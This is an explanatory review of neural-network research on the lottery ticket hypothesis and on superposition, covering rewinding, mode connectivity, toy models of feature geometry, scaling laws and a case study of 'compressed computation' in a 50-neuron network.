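Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, described the changes to the learning rate as brittle and without a principled justification. They left the rate alone and changed the last step of the procedure, resetting the surviving weights to their values at step k, early in training, instead of to their initial values. This is called rewinding. The revised hypothesis is that if a network takes T steps to reach its accuracy, there is a k much smaller than T and a sparse mask m for which m ⊙ W_k reaches at least the same accuracy in the remaining T − k steps, where W_k is the weights of the whole network at step k.

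Rewinding to a very early point in training was enough. Step 100 of 112,000 worked for VGG-19, and step 500 of 30,000 worked for the ResNet, both without warmup. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 subnetwork rewound to epoch 6 of 90 matched the full network's accuracy with only 20 per cent of its weights. Subnetworks reset to the very start lost accuracy with any amount of pruning and did no better than ones with fresh random weights.

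The revised claim is weaker because the whole network has already learned something from the data by step k, and the surviving weights carry some of that learning. Their success no longer shows that the random initialization was lucky, so Frankle and his co-authors stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead.

### Does the order of the data decide where training ends?

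The same four authors looked for what separates the networks where resetting to the start works from those where it doesn't. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a network with identical weights and trained them on the same images in different random orders, with different random alterations such as flips. This gave two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error E of networks on the straight line between the two:

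instability = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the error stays flat along the line, both copies have ended in the same low-error region. If it rises, a barrier separates them, and the order of the data decided which side each copy ended on. They counted a network as stable if the rise was below 2 percentage points.

Among the unpruned networks, only LeNet-300-100 was stable from the start. In the others, the error halfway between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. They became stable later, ResNet-20 after 3 per cent of training and ResNet-50 after 20 per cent. Heavily pruned subnetworks followed a similar pattern but became stable no later than the whole network, and often sooner. The table gives accuracies in per cent for subnetworks reset to their weights at the start of training.

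| Network and dataset | Whole network | Subnetwork, original weights | Subnetwork, fresh weights | When the subnetwork with original weights is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | From the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | After 0.8% of training |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 | From the start |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | After 1.6% of training |
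| VGG-16, low learning rate | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 | From the start |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | After 5.5% of training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | After 3.5% of training |

The subnetworks that matched the whole network were exactly the ones that were stable from the start. When the others were rewound to later points in training, they began to match it at about the point where they became stable. The low learning rate is especially informative because Frankle and Carbin had picked it to make the tickets work, before anyone had measured stability.

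Stability can't be sufficient for matching the whole network's accuracy, though. Randomly pruned LeNet subnetworks showed only a slight rise in error along the line, but their accuracy was 96.7 per cent, well below the whole network's. The match in timing also held only for part of the range of pruning levels. In ResNet-20, it held when 13 to 51 per cent of the weights remained.

*Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) draws a different conclusion from the same link. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, and when every batch contains the whole dataset, the order of the data has no effect. Any network can therefore be made stable from the start, leaving aside random alterations of the images. On this view, stability is a property of the training method rather than the network, and winning tickets may exist in every network, even where pruning fails to find them.

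The 2019 papers can't rule this out, as *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* acknowledges. The original hypothesis is only that a suitable mask exists. Even LeNet-300-100 has 2^266,200 possible masks, far too many to check them all, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. But the burden of proof is on those who think the tickets exist, and the procedure has not found them in large networks under ordinary training.

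### Why safety researchers cared

Frankle and Carbin also made a bolder conjecture, which they did not test. They proposed that gradient descent finds a well-initialised subnetwork and mainly trains that. Larger networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, treats whether this conjecture is true as the crucial question for alignment. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review on the same forum, argues that any research that helps explain training is valuable, because behavioural tests alone are unlikely to reveal dangerous patterns of cognition.

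The pruning experiments give this conjecture little support. They show that some subnetworks can learn alone, but this doesn't imply that the whole network learns by training one of them. And in the larger networks, the experiments found such subnetworks only after the whole network had received some training.

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that a random network can contain a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports that an earlier group matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet by deleting weights from a random Wide ResNet-50 and leaving the rest untrained. Researchers later proved that, for any given target network, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. These results reveal little about what gradient descent does to the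 weights, because the learning here consists of choosing which weights to keep.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the version with rewinding. Frankle's doctoral thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), finds the subnetworks at the start of training in small settings and less than 5 per cent of the way through training in large ones. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) likewise describes rewinding as necessary for finding tickets reliably in large networks. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes another variant, in which the surviving weights keep their trained values and only the learning rate returns to its earlier schedule.

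In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer a new explanation of why masks fail with fresh random weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's function. Two networks with different initial weights may therefore learn similar solutions with their neurons in a different order. A mask from the first network will then delete the wrong connections in the second.

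To test this, Adnan and colleagues trained two full networks, paired neurons that responded alike, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rearranged mask beat the unchanged one at every width of ResNet-20 they tried, and they also report improvements for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The results suggest that the original control partly measured a mismatch between mask and weights, rather than the effect of unlucky new starting weights. However, the rearranged masks also worked poorly when applied at the start of training and needed rewinding. The method doesn't save computation, since it requires training both full networks first.

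*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) noted that the original hypothesis was still unproven, because a proof has to cover training as well as compression. The paper, published at a conference as Wang et al. (2026), proves the related statement that a wide network can be compressed to a far narrower one that learns in the same way and reaches the same result. The theorem is about reducing the network's width, whereas Frankle and Carbin delete individual weights and keep the initial values of the rest.

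Researchers can still say the most about what a ticket is when they study small networks. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies networks that compute logical formulas, so the experimenters know which features a network needs. It finds that a winning ticket preserves places in the network where the weights are already close to the patterns that will eventually represent parts of the formula. The authors claim only that, for small networks of this kind, "we can probably understand your lottery tickets".

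### Language models

Researchers have found matching subnetworks in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), they did so by resetting the weights to their values after several training steps, as with the large image networks. But *The Journey Matters* (2025) points out that repeatedly pruning and retraining language models of current size takes too much compute to be practical, so such studies are still limited to smaller models. The revised claim is therefore mostly untested on the largest models.

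Pruning after training takes much less computation, but it addresses a different question. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), deleting the smallest half of the weights in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lowered its mean score on six tests from 65.2 to 60.5, and deleting 65 per cent lowered it to 47.0. These figures can't be compared with the 3.6 per cent of weights that were enough for LeNet-300-100, because LeNet's surviving weights were retrained after every round of pruning.

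More recent work applies the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training by reward changes only a small part of a model's weights, and that training this part alone almost reproduces the fully fine-tuned model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) argues that random sparse subnetworks suffice when the rewards come from answers that can be checked automatically. Random subnetworks failed in Frankle and Carbin's experiments, probably because those networks started from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones.

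## Networks that represent more features than they have dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic studied how few dimensions a layer needs to represent features, or properties of its input, using networks with as few as four parameters. They showed that a trained network can fit five features into a layer with two dimensions, which outputs only two numbers, if the features are rarely active at the same time. This arrangement is called superposition, and sparse autoencoders are meant to undo it.

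Researchers studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, because of its relevance to safety. A complete list of the features a model represents would help show that it will never deliberately deceive. If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could get this list by going through the neurons. But most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and superposition would explain why.

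### The model and its loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the biases b so that the output x′ matches the input x. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the m-dimensional space. The network has nm + n parameters, or 15 for five features in two dimensions.

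Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs themselves, so they knew the true features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much errors on it count in the loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is the interference, the part of the output that comes from other features. For vectors of length 1, Wᵢ · Wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero only if they are perpendicular. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of m dimensions, so a network that represents more than m features there must have some interference.

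### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, with weights +1 and −1. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, h is negative and the outputs are again correct. The scheme fails when both are active. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give outputs of 0.3 and 0, and if the strengths are equal, both outputs are 0.

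*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates the errors for two features that are each either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability p. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of its variance left unexplained is p²/[p(1 − p)] = p/(1 − p). This share is about 5 per cent for features active 5 per cent of the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

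Without the ReLU, the result is much worse. The best linear estimate of the first feature is p + h/2, which gives p + 0.5 when only the first feature is active and p − 0.5 when only the second is. Each feature contributes half of the variation in h, and a linear formula can't separate them, so half of each feature's variance stays unexplained however rare the features are. Interpretability researchers often use linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to activations, to test whether a network represents a feature, but a low probe score doesn't show that the feature is absent.

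The network could instead use its one dimension for the first feature and ignore the second. If it always outputs zero for the second feature, the expected squared error is p. The overlapping scheme has an error of 2p², so it is better when p is below one half. If the network uses the bias to output the second feature's average value, the error is p(1 − p) and the threshold falls to one third. At p = 0.05, using the bias this way gives an error of 0.0475, while overlapping gives 0.005.

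### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, the best solution that Elhage and colleagues found is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. For vectors of length 1, the overlaps are therefore cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the five outputs before the ReLU are

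1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The correct answer is 1 followed by four zeros. The ReLU sets both values of −0.81 to zero, which eliminates 1.31 of the total squared error of 1.50. It leaves both values of 0.31 unchanged.

Inputs like this one matter most. When each of five features is active 5 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of inputs have no active features, 20 per cent have exactly one, and only 2 per cent have two or more. The table compares the pentagon with two alternatives when one randomly chosen feature is active with strength 1. All vectors have length 1, and there are no biases.

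| Arrangement | Average squared error without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features perpendicular, three dropped | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Pentagon, none dropped | 1.50 | 0.19 |

Without the ReLU, each extra feature increases the total error, so a linear network does best by keeping two features and dropping three. With the ReLU, representing more features lowers the error, and the network does best by arranging all five in a pentagon. The pentagon's error is only slightly lower than that of two opposite pairs, and small changes in the data can reverse their ranking. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the other four moved towards it, and beyond a certain point the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped.

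A negative bias can remove the remaining overlaps of 0.31, but the network then reproduces weaker features less accurately. If each vector has a length of 1.2 and each bias is −0.45, a feature with strength 1 comes out as 0.99 and its neighbours come out as zero, but a feature with strength 0.5 comes out as only 0.27. Training produced a compromise, with slightly negative biases and vectors slightly longer than 1.

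### From dropping features to overlapping them

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 70 per cent as important as the one before. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, the network represented more than five, at first by placing less important features in opposite pairs. When the features were sparser still, even the most important ones shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

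*Toy Models of Superposition* isolates the change by returning to two features in one dimension. The researchers varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the chance of a feature being active from 100 per cent down to 1 per cent. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The second feature was either dropped, given the dimension to itself or stored in the same dimension as the first but in the opposite direction. The boundaries between these outcomes seemed sharp, and a calculation of the loss for each arrangement predicted similar ones.

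In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved this case exactly for a network without biases and found a fourth outcome. When both features are important and often active, both weights can end up near +0.71. The network then outputs half the sum of the two features for each of them, so it no longer distinguishes them. McGrath also found that some of the boundaries are gradual. The original calculation did not show this because it compared only three arrangements chosen in advance.

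### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With many equally important features, the directions formed a few regular shapes. To detect these in more than three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. For two opposite features of length 1, the sum is 1 + 1, so each gets half a dimension. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a handful of fractions:

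| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. A network can combine several shapes by placing them in perpendicular parts of the space, so that features in one shape don't interfere with those in another. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves as they repel each other. Minimising the loss is a similar problem of spreading points over a sphere if all the represented features have vectors of length 1, there are no biases and only one feature is active at a time.

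Well-separated directions don't guarantee that a network can recover every combination of features. In the triangle, all overlaps are −0.5, so the ReLU removes all interference from a single active feature. But the three vectors add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that three equally active features therefore give the same hidden values as no active features, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

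### Which results depend on the design

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results from an early draft, without using the original code. The model is easy to rebuild because a formula, a loss and a few numbers specify it almost completely.

The details are less robust. The Redwood group found that the boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share dimensions and giving it its own dimension looked quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues report that features in a related model with a quadratic activation function tend to form one large overlapping group, whereas those in the ReLU model form separate small shapes. Correlations between features also affected their arrangement in the original experiments. Features that occurred together were perpendicular if there was room and side by side if there wasn't, while features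 that rarely occurred together were often opposite each other.

A single training run also does not always produce the published solution. Networks with only two hidden dimensions were hard to train, so Elhage and colleagues trained each one several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a version that also had a ReLU on the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 networks for each plot and showed the best. This is a fair way to find the optimal arrangement, but it gives less evidence about which arrangement gradient descent usually finds.

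"Toy Models of Superposition" says "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". It describes superposition itself as likely to carry over, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. It treats the geometry as much less certain and suggests that the regular shapes may be partly a quirk of the toy model.

### A loss that counts only active features

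Whether the ReLU is essential, as it seems to be in all of these examples, depends on the loss. A later variant without a ReLU compresses 100 features into two dimensions. Each training example has one target feature with a strength between 0 and 1, and other features may be present at strengths up to 0.1. The loss is the squared error on the target feature alone, so wrong outputs for the other 99 don't increase it.

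The experimenters activated one feature at a time and checked whether that feature's output was the largest. In a run where other features were present in almost every training example, the network passed this test for 31 of the 100 features. When no other features were present during training, it could easily pass for more than 50. The network therefore fit dozens of features into two dimensions without a nonlinear function.

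The test is much easier than the original task, however. Suppose the 100 vectors had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. Activating one feature at strength 1 would give an output of 1 for that feature and 0.998 for each of its neighbours. The right output would still be the largest, but if a neighbour's vector were slightly longer, that neighbour's output would be larger. The ordinary squared error would be 49, whereas outputting all zeros would give an error of only 1.

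Critics objected that later layers of a real network need to read features with little interference, and that ignoring inactive features makes the problem unrealistically easy. The experimenters, who had spent about 30 hours on the work and were not confident in it, agreed that the setting was different but argued that real networks might cope with heavy interference in some other way. The loss also performs part of the ReLU's function, because it selects the target output and discards the rest.

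The usual loss for language models lies between the two. It depends only on the probability of the correct next token (a word or part of a word), but that probability falls when the logits for other tokens rise. Interference therefore raises the loss, although the outputs for wrong tokens don't have to be zero. The variant shows that how many features fit into a layer depends on how accurately the network has to read them, and nobody has a formula for that in the hidden layers of a large model.

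### Superposition and the benefits of width

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its number of parameters, a regularity called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model to propose an explanation in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They made all features equally important but had the i-th most common feature appear with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. They fixed the number of features at 1,000 and varied the width m from 10 to 100.

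In these experiments, weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network keeps only the most frequent features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it drops. A reversed version pulls every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network represents nearly all of them. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the total frequency of the dropped features under ordinary weight decay falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. The benefit of extra width therefore depends on the data.

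In the second case, the loss comes from interference. When only feature j is active, the error on feature i is roughly Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which contributes its square to the loss. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in m dimensions sum to 1, so each averages 1/m if the vector's direction is random. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors therefore also averages 1/m, and doubling the width should halve the loss. The loss in the trained networks followed this rule when the feature frequencies were fairly even. When the frequencies were very uneven, the loss fell faster, at a rate that again depended on α. The argument assumes that the vectors point evenly in all directions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve the model rigorously.

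They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's last weight matrix, which turns the final activations into one logit per token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). An estimate based on the published scaling law of Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

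The exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but they don't show that interference is the cause. Random vectors would also have a squared overlap of 1/m, so finding it in the last weight matrix reveals little about what training did. Wider models are usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues note that part of the improvement may come from depth. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the last matrix, not the layers in between.

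Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate width from depth. They write the loss as

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ measures training time, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the part that no model can remove. With these exponents fixed in advance, the formula fits the losses of the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. Liu and Gore call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive than that on training time, because the models span a limited range of sizes. The Chinchilla models cover more widths and depths and support the formula better. Still, a good fit shows only that the formula is compatible with the data. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a language model while keeping its width fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

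Even within the toy model, the 1/m rule holds only above a certain width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks split the features into two groups, giving one group vectors of similar length and the other almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, the first group grew steadily until it included every feature. With n features, of which E are active on average, the critical width is proportional to

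E log(n/E)

For this example, the expression is about 265, which must be multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the strengths of active features vary. Below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features and falls slowly as the network gets wider. Above it, the loss comes mostly from interference and falls roughly as 1/m. The networks used superposition on both sides of the critical width, since even the narrow ones represented more features than they had dimensions.

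Guo and colleagues point to a similar result in language models. Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger one and found that the loss levelled off at a floor when the models were below a critical width. This width followed the same formula. Sarkar and Deka attributed the floor to features that the narrow models dropped.

### Direct and inferred evidence in large models

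Researchers can read the toy model's feature directions off W and check how well the network recovers each feature, but in a trained language model they have to find the features first. Shi and colleagues set two conditions for superposition: the feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover each feature to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features, researchers would need to identify more than m features that meet both conditions. None of the evidence from trained language models that the survey reviews meets this standard.

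The overlap between token directions comes closest to a direct observation of the first condition. The vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens and the layers have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. But engineers chose the tokens as the model's outputs, so this overlap provides little evidence about what the model represents in its hidden layers.

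For hidden layers, some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2023 study of the Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe. Single neurons in the early layers responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. This would be expected if the network spreads a feature over several shared neurons. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not try to count more features than neurons, and the neurons might instead represent finer features that happen to combine in this way.

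Polysemantic neurons, which superposition was meant to explain, are weaker evidence of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features with perpendicular directions. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the features still don't interfere. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, because random initial weights may happen to favour the same neuron for several features.

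Researchers disagree most about whether results from sparse autoencoders are evidence for superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that they provide "direct empirical evidence for superposition", because sparse autoencoders find far more interpretable directions than there are dimensions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that many of these directions are easier to interpret than neurons and that some influence the model's behaviour, but says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, cites the toy models as proof only that superposition occurs in some situations.

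The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million directions, of which about 12 million were ever active. The experimenters choose the dictionary's size, so the total doesn't show how many features the model has. The number of active directions isn't a count of features either, since an autoencoder can split one feature into several directions or, as in the tests on artificial data, miss the true features. Still, if a layer has a few thousand dimensions and even one in a hundred of the active directions matched a distinct feature, there would be about 120,000 features, far more than dimensions. This makes superposition likely but doesn't prove it, because no one knows what share of the directions match features that the model itself uses.

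The evidence from adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, is also indirect. In the toy model, such changes can activate many overlapping features at once, and Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed. If the same mechanism operates in larger networks, training them to resist such attacks should reduce superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two studies that tested this, each using a different proxy for the number of features. In one, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust image classifiers, which would fit with less superposition. In the other, the estimated number of features sometimes rose with robustness.

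All of these estimates assume that a feature is a single direction. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a plane, and editing the activations in that plane changes the models' answers to questions about days. Researchers disagree about whether the circle is one feature or several, since compressing several correlated features into fewer dimensions can also produce a circle.

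## A 50-neuron network that seemed to compute 100 functions

A layer can store many features in few dimensions, but a network also has to calculate new things from them. In 2025 researchers trained a network with 50 hidden neurons that appeared to compute 100 nonlinear functions. A group that included one of the original researchers then traced its good score to a side effect of a single connection. In a later version that dropped this connection and penalised the fourth power of the error instead of the square, the neurons did come to share the computation.

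### Storing features and computing with them

In the toy model of superposition, the correct output is the input itself, and the ReLU only has to remove interference. Suppose instead that a network must output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. One hidden ReLU neuron can compute one such function. With 50 neurons, the network must either leave out half of the functions or use each neuron for several of them. Researchers call the second option computation in superposition. Like storing features in superposition, it can only work if few inputs are active at the same time.

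In theory, computing needs more neurons than storing. A standard test is to compute the logical AND of every pair among many yes-or-no inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a design by Kaarel Hänni and co-authors in which each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires only if at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the neurons connected to both inputs. The design provably works for wide enough layers, but the required width includes a factor that reaches about 25 billion for a million inputs. The proof also doesn't show that gradient descent would find such weights, so researchers wanted a trained example.

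### The network and the method it was built to test

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, needed a network with shared neurons to test a new interpretability method. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into parts, whereas this method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits its weights. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, APD should collect them into one component. The components have to meet three conditions:

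- Together they add up to the network's original weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed to process any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, meaning that it reads from and writes to few directions.

APD first uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then keeps only the components with the largest estimated effects and trains them to reproduce the original output.

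The test network has 100 inputs. Each is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. An embedding, here a fixed matrix E of random numbers, gives each input its own direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and writes back to it, and the transpose of E turns the result into 100 outputs. The network also has a residual connection, a path that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Language models use such paths throughout. The whole network computes

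ŷ = Eᵀ(Ex + W_out ReLU(W_in Ex))

and its target for each input is x + ReLU(x). The residual path was meant to supply x, leaving the neurons to supply ReLU(x). Only W_in and W_out are trained, which makes 100,000 weights.

A network that didn't share neurons between functions could give one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. An ignored function causes no error when its input is negative, because the correct ReLU output is then zero. When the input is positive, the average squared error is 1/3, so the average over both cases is 1/6. The 50 functions with their own neurons have no error, so this naive solution has a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all 100 inputs much alike, with several neurons contributing to each, so it seemed to be computing all 100 functions with shared neurons.

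APD split the weights into components that each handled mostly one input. When Braun and colleagues removed a random half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output barely changed. Removing the components for the active inputs raised the error sharply.

Computation in superposition should depend on how rarely the inputs are active, but the network's solution seemed to depend on this less than expected. Braun and colleagues therefore called the phenomenon "compressed computation" and left open whether it was computation in superposition.

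### How the residual path changed the task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the residual path doesn't supply exactly x. It supplies EᵀEx, which would equal x only if the 100 directions in E were all perpendicular. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of about 0.03 in either direction. The neurons have to make up the difference, so their real target is

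ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − EᵀE

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The matrix M mixes each input into the targets for the others.

Two inputs with directions (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995) are enough to show the effect. Both directions have length 1 and their dot product is 0.1, so EᵀE has 1s on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. M therefore has 0s on the diagonal and −0.1 elsewhere.

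| Input x | Output of the residual path | Target x + ReLU(x) | Left for the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (2, 0) | (1, −0.1) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.1) |
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | (2, 2) | (0.9, 0.9) |

In the first row, the second input is zero, but to cancel the leak from the first input, the neurons still have to output −0.1 for the second.

The leaks in the real network are smaller, but each active input causes 99 of them. A network that computed 50 of the functions and did not correct for the leaks would have a loss of about 0.116, rather than the 0.083 that applies to the clean target. The residual path therefore seems to make the task harder, whereas Braun and colleagues had supposed that it merely helped training. The earlier blog version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* describes two tests of that idea.

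In the first test, the experimenters dropped the embedding, trained the 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, and varied the size of M. With M = 0, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. As the typical entry of M grew, the loss fell almost linearly, reached its minimum near 0.03 and then rose again. A random symmetric matrix gave almost the same results as an M that came from an embedding. In the second test, they trained a network with the mixing term Mx and then continued training on ReLU(x) alone. The loss rose at once to the naive level or above, whereas it should have stayed low if the mixing had only helped the network find a good solution.

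Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. The central result is still secure, because a later study with ten seeds also found the naive solution without mixing and with squared-error loss.

Adding M lowers the loss, even though it gives the network extra work, because the network can't cover the whole task. For inputs with a single active feature of positive strength, all 100 answers pass through 50 neurons and a linear output, so they can cover at most 50 independent directions. With M = 0, the correct answers spread equally over 100 directions, so the network misses half of the task whichever 50 it covers, and the loss can't fall below 0.083. Adding M stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a network that covers the 50 largest misses less of the task. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read from and write to the 50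 or so directions that M stretches. They have not fully explained the trained weights, though. Weights they built by hand from M beat the naive solution but not the trained network.

Bhagat and colleagues also explained that the solution had seemed insensitive to sparsity because Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Tests at other sparsity levels revealed two distinct solutions. Networks trained on sparse inputs spread their neurons over all features but did worse on dense inputs, while those trained on dense inputs dedicated one neuron to each of about half the features.

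The embedding width of 1,000 also mattered. Braun and colleagues chose it because the trained network beat the naive solution at that width, while narrower embeddings caused too much interference. That width also gives overlaps close to the most helpful size, so choosing a width where the network beat the naive solution also selected for the mixing that produced the advantage.

### Why squared error does not reward sharing

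Removing the residual path makes the target clean but doesn't lead neurons to share the work. A 2026 post by Linda and Phil on the forum LessWrong explains why with a smaller example. In it, a network must pass three features through two dimensions and read them out linearly, with one feature active at a time. The network can keep two features and drop the third, or arrange all three in a triangle. With the best scaling, the triangle outputs 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the others, so all three outputs are wrong by 1/3.

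| Arrangement | Errors | Average sum of squares | Average sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | 1 when that feature is active, otherwise none | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Triangle | 1/3 on every output | 0.333 | 0.037 |

Both solutions have the same squared error. Linda and Phil suspected that such ties occur generally when only one feature is active, and the argument about directions confirms this. If a network covers D of T directions as well as it can, the total squared error over the T features is T − D, whichever directions it covers. Small differences in the rest of the set-up, or the random initial weights, can therefore determine which solution training finds.

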